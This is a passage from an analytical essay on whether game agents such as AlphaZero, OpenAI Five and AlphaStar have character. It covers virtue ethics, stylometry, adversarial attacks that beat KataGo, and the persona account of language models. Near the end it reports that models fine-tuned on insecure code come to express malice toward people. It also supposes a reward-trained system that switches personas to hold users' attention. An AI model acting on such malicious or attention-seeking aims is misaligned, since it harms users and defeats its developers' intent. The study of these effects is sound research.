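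Aristotle then distinguishes skill from virtue. The products of a skill have their goodness in themselves, so a sound sacrifice is sound whatever mood Anna plays it in. But someone who does a just act is just only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from "a firm and unchangeable character". If Anna reminds her opponent about the clock only because the arbiter is watching, she isn't a fair player, even though a fair player would do the same thing.

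These are conditions for virtue, and many people have a character without being virtuous. But Aristotle connects character in general with choice. In Book 3, *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, he writes that choices reveal people's characters better than actions do. Choice in this sense requires deliberation. He holds that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and he does not count acts done on the spur of the moment as chosen.

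AlphaZero's search looks a little like deliberation, because it compares possible continuations before it moves. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar took their actions directly from a network, which is closer to acting on the spur of the moment. But AlphaZero compares moves only by the result it expects from them. Its training gave it no reason to choose an attack for its own sake, as a brave person stands her ground because it is brave to do so. In Aristotle's terms, then, most praise for its sacrifices is praise for skill.

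### Doris and the missing dime

Many philosophers treat character traits as dispositions that make behaviour predictable. According to Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, a person who has a trait will display it in situations that call for it with a probability well above chance. Aristotelian traits must also be robust, meaning they hold up under pressure, and a person's good traits should tend to occur together.

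Doris argues that few people are like this. One of his examples is a 1972 experiment at a shopping centre, in which an accomplice of the researchers dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime that the researchers left in the coin slot, 14 helped. Only one of the 25 others did. Finding a dime seems to have mattered more than whether the caller was a kind person.

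Doris concludes that people have many "local" traits, tied to particular kinds of situation, and that the same person can have both good and bad ones. He doesn't claim that robust traits never occur. A review of his later book *Lack of Character* gives the example of Henry, who may be reliably honest at work but not elsewhere. Likewise, Anna might attack fearlessly in casual games but agree to a timid draw when a prize is at stake. Someone who had watched only the casual games would call her bold and wrongly expect her to attack in the last round of a tournament.

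The dime experiment observed each caller only once, so it shows that a situation can change how many people help, but not how much any one person's behaviour varies. Gopal Sreenivasan argues in *Errors about errors* (2002) that the situations in such experiments are inadequate tests of a trait. Rachana Kamtekar objects in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments look for isolated tendencies to behave in stereotyped ways, whereas virtue ethics is concerned with character as a whole, including how people reason.

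Jonathan Webber offers a less demanding definition, in which a trait is an inclination of a certain strength to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of stimulus. A person can have an inclination and still act on a stronger one. Anna may have been bold all along, and taken the draw in the last round because she wanted the prize money more than usual. But the same defence could be used to explain away any behaviour that doesn't fit a trait. If Anna played timidly in most of her games, it would be hard to go on calling her bold, however many competing inclinations she had.

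Doris also considers a reading of Aristotle that puts less weight on behaviour. John McDowell describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what matters morally. On this view, a kind person notices that a stranger needs help, even if she sometimes fails to give it. Doris replies that it would be odd to remember someone for admirable perception and average behaviour. AlphaZero has almost the opposite problem. It acts very reliably on its distinctive evaluations of positions, but it is sensitive to who is likely to win, not to what matters morally.

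### A stable pattern of variation

The psychologist Walter Mischel helped start the debate in the 1960s by questioning whether people behave consistently across situations. Three years before Doris's paper, Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, offered a way to keep the idea of personality while accepting that behavior varies. They proposed that each person's behavior varies in a characteristic way, which can be written as a list of if–then statements. For example, a person might laugh if a friend teases her but sulk if her boss does.

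Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded how the child behaved in five kinds of situation:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened them;
- another child approached them in a friendly way;
- an adult praised them;
- an adult warned them;
- an adult punished them by excluding them from an activity for a while.

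The researchers first removed what was typical of each situation. If a child's rate of some behaviour was *x*, and the average and standard deviation for all the children in that situation were *m* and *s*, the child's score was

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

A child who shouts when teased gets a score near zero if most children shout when teased. The five scores together make a profile. The researchers calculated two profiles for each child from separate sets of occasions, then measured how closely the two matched. If children differed only in their overall level of a behaviour, and the rest was noise, the average correlation between the two profiles would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. So the profiles were partly stable, though only weakly for friendly talk.

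The same calculation can distinguish players who have the same average. Suppose that players of Anna and Ben's strength sacrifice material in 20 per cent of level positions, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and in 10 per cent of winning ones, with a standard deviation of 5. Anna sacrifices in 35 per cent of level positions and 5 per cent of winning ones, so her scores are +1.5 and −1. Ben sacrifices in 20 per cent of both, so his scores are 0 and +2. If they meet equal numbers of each kind of position, both have an overall rate of 20 per cent. But Anna takes risks to get ahead and then becomes careful, while Ben is unusual only in how often he sacrifices when he is already winning.

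JerAx described OpenAI Five as aggressive at times but cautious once it was winning. On Mischel and Shoda's view, that change can itself be part of OpenAI Five's style.

Doris knew of the camp research, and his view could accommodate it because a stable if–then pattern looks much like a set of local traits. Whether such patterns amount to character is still in dispute. One child at the camp was especially aggressive towards children who approached in a friendly way, but not when an adult gave a warning. That pattern was fairly stable, but no traditional virtue or vice corresponds to it.

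Mischel and Shoda explain such patterns by factors such as how a person interprets situations, what she expects and feels, and her goals and values. For instance, the aggression would make sense if the child expected every friendly approach to end in mockery. An agent's games can show a pattern without providing this kind of explanation, but observers tend to add one anyway. In *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel found that people used someone's stable if–then pattern to infer motives, and then used those motives to judge traits. A more careful description of an agent's play may therefore make the agent seem to have a motive, even when the description is evidence only of a pattern.

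### Is successful prediction enough?

Daniel Dennett would worry less about what lies behind the pattern. He distinguishes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move: calculating it from the physics of the circuits, working it out from the design of the program, or treating the computer as a player who wants to win and asking what such a player would do. An opponent will usually do best with the third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. He holds that anything whose behaviour this stance predicts well enough has beliefs and desires in the sense that matters.

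Dennett's best-known example is a flaw in a chess program, which the designer of a rival program described to him by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program stated this rule. Dennett thought the tendency was a product of many other processes, and that this didn't make the description any worse.

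This argument is quite strong, because people predict one another in the same way, without inspecting anyone's brain. If Anna's opponents know that she "thinks a king in the centre is a target" and prepare accordingly, they have learned something true about her, even if she has never put the thought into words.

However, the same prediction can succeed for very different reasons. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways in which a program could acquire the queen habit:

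- The program may contain a direct instruction to bring the queen out early, which it carries out without ever treating it as a claim that could be true or false.
- It may consider the less valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move with them. If its standard of "acceptable" demands aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will keep reaching the queen too soon.
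- Its tactics for controlling the centre may be poor, so that good opponents can force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. As Cummins remarks, early queen moves are then really the opponent's goal.

Against good opponents all three programs look the same. Against a beginner, who can't force the queen out, the third program loses the habit. If the description were literally true, we would expect the program's belief about queens to survive the change of opponent. Cummins reserves "belief" for something the system represents, can use as a premise in reasoning and can revise in light of evidence. None of these programs has a belief about queens by that standard.

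A description of what an agent believes can also predict its play while adding little to a record of that play. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests that words for beliefs and wants are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He has thermostats in mind, but the point also applies to a chess program. An opponent learns hardly more from "It thinks it should get its queen out early" than from "it gets its queen out early". If the program also avoided exchanging queens and kept lines open for the queen even when this had disadvantages, attributing to it a belief in the queen's power would unify the three tendencies and predict others.

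A disposition is a dependable tendency under certain conditions, so successful prediction is enough to establish one. To establish a trait that explains the tendency, the predictions must also hold in situations where rival explanations would lead us to expect different results.

### Lin on style and preference

In the doctoral dissertation *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that a playing style is a projection of the agent's beliefs, values and intentions. Lin starts from the idea that style exists only where a player has several workable options. If a problem had a single best solution, every competent player would choose it, and the choice would reveal nothing personal. Where several options would work, Lin argues, the player's beliefs and values decide between them, and repeated choices of this kind form what others recognise as a personality.

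Lin uses "belief" broadly, to mean whatever an agent accepts as true or useful and acts on without further justification. The agent's "self" is then its whole system of beliefs, which changes as the agent interacts with the world and as its beliefs compete with one another. Under this definition, it would be hard to deny AlphaZero some kind of identity, since it acts on value estimates that its training kept revising. But the definition is too broad to show that this identity resembles a person's.

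Lin also acknowledges a serious obstacle to inferring preferences from play: the same behaviour can fit many different sets of preferences. Suppose Anna can sacrifice a knight or play a quiet move worth +0.05 on AlphaZero's scale. She may think the sacrifice is worth +0.10 and care only about the result. Or she may think it is worth 0, but enjoy attacking enough to give up as much as 0.1 for it. She sacrifices in both cases, so spectators can't tell which explanation is right.

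A coach could tell the two Annas apart by convincing each that the sacrifice is worth exactly 0. The Anna who cares only about results will then switch to the quiet move, while the Anna who loves attacking will sacrifice anyway, because she has a preference that goes beyond winning.

AlphaZero is much more like the first Anna. Except in near-ties, any apparent love of attack would have to come from its estimates of the result. If it overrated attacks, more training games should correct the error. OpenAI Five is a less clear case because its training rewarded gold and kills as well as victory. If it kept collecting gold after gold had stopped helping it win, that would look like a preference for something besides winning, although one its designers had supplied.

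### A player who never leaves the board

Inferring character from play is also complicated when the players are human. The philosopher Bernard Suits pointed out in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that players accept inefficient ways of reaching a goal so they can play. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she doesn't pick it up and carry it there. C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) develops the idea that players can take on an aim temporarily. Someone may try as hard as she can to win because she enjoys the struggle, and stop caring about the win soon afterwards.

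Anna can therefore attack her young nephew's king without mercy and still be a kind aunt. The game gave her that aim, and she dropped it when the game ended. To learn about her character, we would look beyond her moves to whether she chose a game he could enjoy, how she behaved when he lost, whether she told him about the clock and, most of all, how she acts in the rest of her life.

AlphaZero has no life outside chess. It never decided to play, and it has no other aims to return to after a game. Even if winning is its only aim, that doesn't make it ruthless, because ruthlessness means disregarding something that one could have taken into account. AlphaZero has no opportunity to be either ruthless or considerate. Its input describes the board and the state of the game but nothing about its opponent, and its only possible actions are chess moves, so it can't remind anyone about a clock.

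In some other games, a playing style can come closer to character. Calling one of the agents in the Coins experiments considerate describes how it treats another player's interests, though only within that game. OpenAI Five also played alongside human teammates, which was slightly outside the setting in which it had trained. Neither case provides nearly as much evidence of character as Anna's friends get from seeing her outside the club.

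### Could a style be a thin kind of character?

Some philosophers and many players may still think these requirements are too strict. Suppose an agent shows the same distinctive if–then pattern against many opponents, and its tendencies fit together well enough for an expert to predict what it will do in new positions. People often call a colleague cautious on less evidence. We could say that the agent has character in a thin sense that leaves aside feelings, moral responsibility and deliberate choice.

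But people usually want to know about character because it tells them what to expect in other situations. If Anna reminds opponents about their clocks, the club has some reason to trust her with its money. Doris would warn the club not to rely too heavily on this inference, but it at least makes sense. AlphaZero's willingness to sacrifice a rook gives no reason to expect generosity, or anything else, away from the chessboard. Thin character is a defensible idea as long as people who use it don't draw the conclusions that ordinary character would support.

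A critic can go further and deny that style is character even in this reduced sense. An agent trained only to win makes every choice to serve one aim, which someone else selected. If two such agents play differently, either they differ in their estimates of which moves win or they are choosing arbitrarily between equally good moves. A perfect player would have a style only in the second case. A person, by contrast, shows character when she gives up something she wants for something she cares about more, as Anna does when she gives up her advantage on the clock.

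This argument is strong, but it would also rule out some human traits that we count as character. We call a driver timid even if he wants to arrive quickly and safely as much as everyone else does, and differs only in thinking that overtaking is more dangerous. An agent that consistently overrates threats to its king could be timid in much the same way, and real agents are imperfect enough for such differences to exist. This reply doesn't work for traits such as honesty or kindness, because they concern what a person is willing to give up for others, which an estimate of the chances of winning can't replace.

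### Five conditions

The more of the following conditions a playing style meets, the stronger the case for counting it as character. We can test some of these conditions much better than others by observing play.

1. Consistency across situations. The pattern has to recur when the opponents, openings and stakes change, although it may take the form of a regular change from one kind of situation to another. Observers can test this if they see enough games of different kinds. The program whose opponents forced its queen out would pass against strong players and fail against beginners.

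2. Persistence over time. For Anna, this means that the pattern lasts from one season to the next. A finished network passes too easily, because its parameters stay the same from game to game unless someone trains it again. It is more informative to ask whether a tendency survives further training, which observers can test by comparing games from before and after.

3. Difference from other equally skilled players. If every player of Anna's strength would make the same sacrifice, it shows her skill and not her style. The best test gives several players the same positions and compares their choices. For agents stronger than any human, the comparison has to be with other programs, or with other agents produced by the same training method.

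4. Connection among traits. If Anna's sacrifices, her reluctance to exchange queens and her refusal of early draws have a common source, they should tend to increase or decrease together. Games can reveal that pattern, but not what causes it. A change to Leela's draw score can make many of its choices bolder at once, and that connection comes from a setting that the user controls. Finding the source takes experiments on the agent or an examination of its network.

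5. Expression of something the agent values beyond the set aim. Ordinary games can't establish this for an agent trained to win, since any move that looks like the expression of a value might also be an attempt to win. A test has to make the two conflict, for instance by offering a winning agent an attack that slightly reduces its chances. The experimenters would also need to check that the agent's own value estimate registers the cost, because otherwise the attack could be a simple mistake. For OpenAI Five, they would have to allow for the other rewards in its training as well. An agent that repeatedly accepted a cost it had registered would have some preference besides winning, though it might still not care about attacking in the way that Anna cares about fairness.

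## How stable are these styles across positions, training runs and unfamiliar opponents?

Testing whether a style is consistent, persistent or individual requires a way to measure it. The most developed measures come from research on human players, who have billions of recorded games online.

### Identifying a player from moves alone

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network to recognise chess players by their moves, a task they call behavioural stylometry. The network represents a player in three steps:

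1. It takes each of the player's moves as a pair of boards, one before the move and one after, and turns the pair into a list of 320 numbers.
2. It combines the moves of one game into a list of 512 numbers.
3. It averages these lists over many games to get a single list for the player.

The researchers trained the network on 63.7 million online games by 16,181 players. For each game, the training algorithm calculated a similarity *S*ₖ between the game and the average for each player *k* in a small group. It then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

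$$L = -S_{\text{own}} + \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

where *S*ₒwₙ is the game's similarity to the person who really played it. With two candidates, a game that scores 2 for its own player and 0 for the other gives a loss of about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is about 2.13. Training therefore moves each player's games closer together and further from everyone else's.

In the main test, the network received 100 games by an unknown player and had to identify that player among 2,844 candidates, given another 100 games by each. The researchers removed all moves up to move 15 so that memorised openings couldn't help. The network identified the right player 86 per cent of the time, for players whose games it had never trained on. With the openings included, it was right 98 per cent of the time. Among players rated close to 1900, it scored 93 per cent without the openings, so it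 wasn't just detecting differences in skill.

The network did much worse with high-ranked players, identifying only 31 per cent of them from 2,157 candidates. It had trained on amateurs, so it may have missed differences that matter at the top level, or strong players may make more similar choices. Anyone who applied the method to agents stronger than all humans would face the same uncertainty.

More recent work has extended these measures. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a model that can both identify a person's style and play in it, and also applies stylometry to Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo and Rautureau, 2026) tells players apart by how their moves spread over a simplified map of positions. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) uses stylometry to check the personas of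 chess language models. These studies concern people or programs that imitate people, not agents that learned from their own games.

### Comparing choices in matching situations

Two players can look different just because they reach different positions. A player who is usually winning gets more chances to attack than one who is usually losing, even if both would make the same choices in the same position.

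Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, reduce this problem by comparing players only where they faced matching situations. A network sorts game screens or board positions into groups that count as the same situation. Within each group, the method finds how often each player chose each action, and then scores how far the two sets of choices overlap. One version of the score is the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

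$$BC = \sum_a \sqrt{p_a\, q_a}$$

Here *p*ₐ and *q*ₐ are the shares of occasions on which the two players took action *a*. The score is 1 if they choose in exactly the same proportions and 0 if they never choose the same action. Suppose Anna and Ben each either attack or defend in one kind of position, and Anna attacks 90 per cent of the time. They score about 0.89 if Ben attacks 50 per cent of the time and 0.6 if he attacks 10 per cent of the time. The method averages the scores over all the situations both players have met.

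Lin and colleagues tested several versions of their measure on two racing games and seven Atari games. With the best version, they identified the right player more than 90 per cent of the time from 512 recorded choices, less than half a game. Each Atari game had 20 agents, five trained with each of four algorithms. So agents trained with the same algorithm on the same rewards still had recognisably different habits.

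They also identified 200 human Go players with about 97 per cent accuracy from 100 games each. The players ranged from 1 dan to 9 dan, so differences in skill may have made them easier to tell apart. Accuracy also depended on how finely the network sorted the positions. With the coarsest sorting, accuracy over complete games was only 50 per cent.

Neither McIlroy-Young and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested an agent that trained against copies of itself. The evidence about stability for AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar therefore comes mostly from expert observers and the developers' own reports.

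### Does AlphaZero play the same way in every opening?

Sadler's claim that AlphaZero tries to play its own way in all sorts of positions should be taken seriously, but research on human players gives a reason to check it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided each person's games as White into those that began with 1.e4 and those with 1.d4. On average, the two sets were as far apart as sets of games by different people.

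If Sadler is right, AlphaZero is more uniform than these human players, at least by that measure. But the measure may mainly reflect the pawn structures that each opening produces. It could then miss the consistency Sadler noticed, such as a readiness to give up a pawn for an attack whatever the structure.

A proper check would need a definition of the style that was fixed before anyone looked at the games. One possible measure is the number of games in which AlphaZero gives up material and doesn't win it back within ten moves. The games would have to be a random sample covering several opponents and many openings, including some that AlphaZero wouldn't choose. Other strong programs would also have to play from the same positions, because some openings lead any good player towards sacrifices.

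The 210 games against Stockfish that DeepMind released are too few to show whether AlphaZero's style is stable across openings, and they are all against one opponent. Ten openings would get only 21 games each if the games were spread evenly. Even if AlphaZero's true rate of sacrificing were 30 per cent in every opening, chance alone would often make the observed rates vary between about 10 and 50 per cent, and AlphaZero would look inconsistent. A researcher would need about 290 games from each opening to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30 and 20 per cent.

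OpenAI Five, by contrast, played more than 7,000 public games, which is plenty, but Berner and colleagues report how many it won and not how often it attacked when ahead or behind. Those attack figures could settle their disagreement with JerAx about whether it took more risks when losing.

### Tendencies that disappeared during training

AlphaStar's style changed greatly during training. DeepMind reports that early in the 14-day league, the agents favoured "cheesy" strategies, which are surprise attacks that win quickly or leave the attacker badly behind. They rushed their opponents with Photon Cannons, defensive towers that can be built next to an enemy base, or with invisible soldiers called Dark Templars. Agents abandoned these strategies as training continued. Later agents built more workers than a base seemed to need, to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two flying units called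 Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers.

The AlphaStar agents that people met came from the final stage of training, which was final only because DeepMind chose to stop there. If it had stopped much earlier, professionals might have described AlphaStar as a reckless gambler, so the final agents' style isn't necessarily its real character.

It is also unclear whose character would have changed, because the league kept frozen copies of its early members. An agent that rushed on the second day would still rush if someone loaded it today. DeepMind did follow one agent through training, the fourth of those it chose to play MaNa, and that agent's strategy and mix of units also changed.

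People also change, and a careful adult who was a reckless teenager still has a character. But we usually expect something she cares about to explain both periods, or an experience to explain the change. An interest in winning explains both periods of AlphaStar's play. Rushes win only until opponents learn to defend against them, so the early agents probably attacked that way because it worked at the time, not because they had a lasting taste for risk.

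OpenAI Five gives better evidence of persistence. Berner and colleagues write that it kept many of its early characteristics as its play became more like human play, and still relied heavily on large group battles. This tendency lasted through ten months of training and repeated changes to the network and the game. The evidence is informal, though, because they were summarising the kinds of comments human players made.

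Lin and colleagues measured change more precisely in an agent for 2048, a single-player number puzzle. They saved the agent ten times, once every million games of training. Two of their measures identified which of the ten versions had played, based on its choices, with 98.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A training run can evidently keep changing an agent's choices in detectable ways, but this accuracy doesn't show whether a spectator would have noticed any difference in style.

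### Several players under one name

TLO and MaNa faced a different AlphaStar agent in each game. TLO saw a wide variety of units and build orders, and MaNa said after his defeat that AlphaStar had used different strategies in almost every game, as if it were a single versatile opponent. Each agent may have been quite narrow, but one game against each is far too few to tell whether it was.

OpenAI had a better opportunity to test individuality. After beating OG, it trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the training system. Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Comparing their styles could have shown which of OpenAI Five's habits came from the rewards and the game and which from the history of one training run, but Berner and colleagues compare only the two agents'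 strength.

### Ten AlphaZeros with different habits

AlphaZero sometimes preferred different openings in separate training runs. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at DeepMind later produced such differences deliberately. They trained a team of ten chess players inside one network, using an extra input to specify the player. Player 0 learned only from game results, while the other nine also received a reward for playing differently from their teammates.

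To calculate this reward, the researchers recorded how often each player's games had each piece on each square, and how long the right to castle lasted. They called the resulting list of averages ψ. For player *i*, the algorithm found the teammate *j* with the most similar list, and gave each position the reward

$$r = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right) \boldsymbol{\phi} \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

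The list **φ** describes the current position, and ℓ₀ is the designers' desired distance between players. The last part is large when the position is typical of player *i* and not of player *j*, and the part in brackets sets its weight. At half the desired distance the weight is 0.875, so player *i* gains by being different. At the desired distance it is 0, and only winning counts. Beyond that distance it is negative and pulls the players back together, which keeps them from playing badly just to be unusual.

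The players developed different habits. Player 5 tended to push the pawn in front of its king's knight and put a bishop behind it. Player 3 castled later than the others and sometimes on the queen's side, while player 2 sometimes used a rook on the third row. In eight popular openings, the team chose a range of moves. Grandmasters have played all of them, although a few are rare.

These differences did not make the players weaker. In quick games from 74 openings, most of the team did better than an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games, and Player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger. Different players did best in different openings, and choosing a player for each opening raised the advantage to about 50 points. So equally strong chess programs can have recognisably different styles.

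Some of the players' apparent individual taste disappeared when they searched further before each move. Zahavy and colleagues counted how many different moves the ten players chose in each of 3,233 opening positions. The average was 2.45 with 400 simulations a move, the number used in training, and 1.65 with 100,000. The researchers suggest that very strong play may leave less room for variety, or that the players had learned to differ specifically at 400 simulations.

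### Defeats in unfamiliar conditions

An agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions because it lacks a skill or because its style changes. Suppose Anna plays in a noisy hall and loses an endgame she has never studied. She lacked a skill, and the defeat is not evidence of whether she is bold. But if the noise makes her choose timid moves in positions she understands well, her boldness is less stable than her friends thought. The famous defeats of game agents are much better evidence of missing skills than of unstable styles.

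According to OpenAI (2018), the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up of heroes for OpenAI Five in the third game of its August 2018 match. Before play began, the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 per cent. The estimate rose to 17 per cent at one point, but OpenAI Five lost after nearly 36 minutes. Before the two games it won, it had estimated its chances at 95 and 76 per cent.

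This looks mostly like a handicap. The agent's low estimate of its chances fits the result, so it wasn't simply misjudging the line-up. We can't tell from the defeat alone whether it also lacked skill with those heroes, or whether its style was stable. Testing its skill would require another strong team to play the same line-up, and testing its style would require checking whether it still fought early and shared its gold.

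For four days in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, to see whether creative or unusual play could beat the agent consistently. The agent played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 of them. It won 99.4 per cent of the games, but this counts 3,140 that the human side abandoned, some of them before play began. Without those games, it won about 99.0 per cent.

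Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 wins against OpenAI Five, so at least one team and at most 13 won more than once. A trick works again only if the agent responds to it in the same way, so a team with a reliable trick would have found both a weakness in OpenAI Five's skill and a stable disposition. The totals don't show whether the successful teams had such a trick or were just very good.

AlphaStar's live defeat by MaNa is even weaker evidence about stability. In this exhibition game, MaNa faced a prototype of the camera version, which DeepMind had trained for only seven days. DeepMind's internal ratings put it almost level with the earlier version, but it was a new agent that MaNa had not played before, so its loss can't show that the earlier agents behaved differently under pressure.

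AlphaZero has trouble with some positions that people find easy. Zahavy and colleagues gave a version of it 53 puzzles that included fortresses, in which the weaker side can draw because the stronger side can't break through. It solved about 4 per cent of them. After it trained on games that started from the puzzle positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96 per cent. So it had mainly lacked suitable practice. If AlphaZero attacks a fortress it can't break, it has merely overestimated its chances, though a spectator may see stubbornness.

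### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The most striking failures happened in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well in general.

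The researchers' first adversary took advantage of the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked this method, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which it then captured. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent even when KataGo searched ten million positions a move.

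Amateurs can beat both adversaries. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues mention a separate attack that beat a copy of AlphaZero for Go in 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent with 800 simulations. The weakness is therefore not unique to KataGo, although none of these results involves AlphaZero playing chess.

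Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. But after some further training against the new version, the adversary won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation of the same attack.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to defend and the adversary then learned to attack again. KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power, still won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations a move.
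- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, a different design that they trained to professional strength. Ring attacks beat it too.

A human player can easily defend against every version of the ring, but KataGo apparently had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because an agent that plays only its equals may never need to learn what a strange opponent could do. The second defence resembles the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, which also trained to find weaknesses. Its failure is a reason to doubt that a league removes every weakness, though it was tested in a different game.

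These defeats show a serious lack of skill, but not unstable behaviour. If anything, KataGo is too predictable, since an opponent can induce the same mistake repeatedly. Its failure to protect stones that form a ring is a reliable if–then pattern, but a poor candidate for a character trait. It is an error rather than a choice between reasonable moves, and other Go programs share it, so it doesn't distinguish one player from another.

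The attacks do limit what we can predict from a description of style. Nobody would guess from KataGo's ordinary games that it could lose a huge group to an opponent whom amateurs can beat. Likewise, Sadler's account may describe AlphaZero's chess very well in games against strong programs and still fail in positions an opponent has built to make it blunder.

### The conditions applied

Connections among traits are harder to judge from the available games. AlphaZero's active pieces, confined enemy kings and early sacrifices sound like parts of one style in Sadler's account, but the account doesn't show that these features increase and decrease together. A researcher could check whether, among the ten players that Zahavy and colleagues trained, those that castle late also push certain pawns or give up more material. With only ten players, the correlation would have to be above about 0.63 to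 be unlikely to arise by chance. The players were also rewarded for differing from one another, which would complicate the result.

None of these studies gave an agent a choice between winning and something else it might prefer, so the last condition is untested for all three systems.

| Condition | AlphaZero (chess) | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across situations | Untested; Sadler's account supports it | Untested; witnesses disagree about its play when behind | Untested |
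| Persistence through further training | Untested for its attacking play | Met for group fights, by the developers' account | Not met for early rushes |
| Difference from equally skilled players | Met for openings, which vary between networks of similar strength | Untested; OpenAI compared Rerun on strength alone | Untested; MaNa met each agent only once |
| Connection among traits | Untested | Untested | Untested |
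| Expression of a value beyond the set aim | Untested | Untested | Untested |

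## What do these styles suggest about other systems trained on reward and their own experience?

Nobody has yet made AlphaZero, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar choose between winning and something else. This gap in the evidence hardly matters for a chess program, but some of the people who built these agents now want to create far more general systems from reward and experience alone. Anyone trying to guess how such a system would treat people has two precedents, the game agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learned mostly from human writing.

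### Characters learned from text

A large language model is a network that first learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous collection of human writing, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then adjust the network so that it gives users the kind of answers they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches the network to simulate a great many personas, because continuing a story well requires keeping track of what each character believes and wants. In their account, post-training then picks out and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant.

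Their account explains an odd experimental result. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the model may also start to express a wish to harm people. On the persona account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. If the training example is a reply *y* to a request *x*, then

$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{persona})\, P(y \mid x, \text{persona})$$

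Suppose, with invented figures, that the model initially assigns a 95 per cent probability to the Assistant being well-meaning and 5 per cent to it being malicious. A well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in 1 per cent of programs, and a malicious one in 50 per cent. A single insecure program then raises the probability of the malicious persona from 5 to about 72 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps as a teaching example, both kinds of programmer would supply it and the probability would stay at 5 per cent. Similarly, researchers have found that the broader malice doesn't appear when they add an explicit request for insecure code to the training examples.

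AlphaZero had no such characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues mention networks that learned chess, shogi and Go from a random start, and conclude that any agency these networks have can't be persona-like. They call it "shoggoth-like", after an alien creature that cartoonists draw behind a friendly mask to represent a language model.

That contrast is about where a character could come from, and doesn't settle whether it would be a bad one. AlphaZero rediscovered many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, so a system can reach human ideas by itself when its task calls for them. But winning at chess takes some understanding of king safety and no kindness.

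Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like a neutral simulator, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the persona. At the other, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, reward training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas. If a company rewarded its chatbot for holding users' attention, the system could learn to keep changing persona until one held it. The system would then pursue attention even though none of its personas has that goal.

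Some of their evidence doesn't fit the idea of a pure simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the Assistant will get an easy probability problem (heads) or have to write a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's, yet it gave "heads" an 88 per cent probability and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two nearly equal probabilities. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

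They also expect that much more post-training would leave more room for aims that don't come from any persona, although post-training grew a great deal in 2025 and they saw no sign that their account had become a worse guide. If more post-training does have this effect, the game agents become a more relevant precedent for language models as the share of reward training rises.

### The argument that reward and planning lead to ruthlessness

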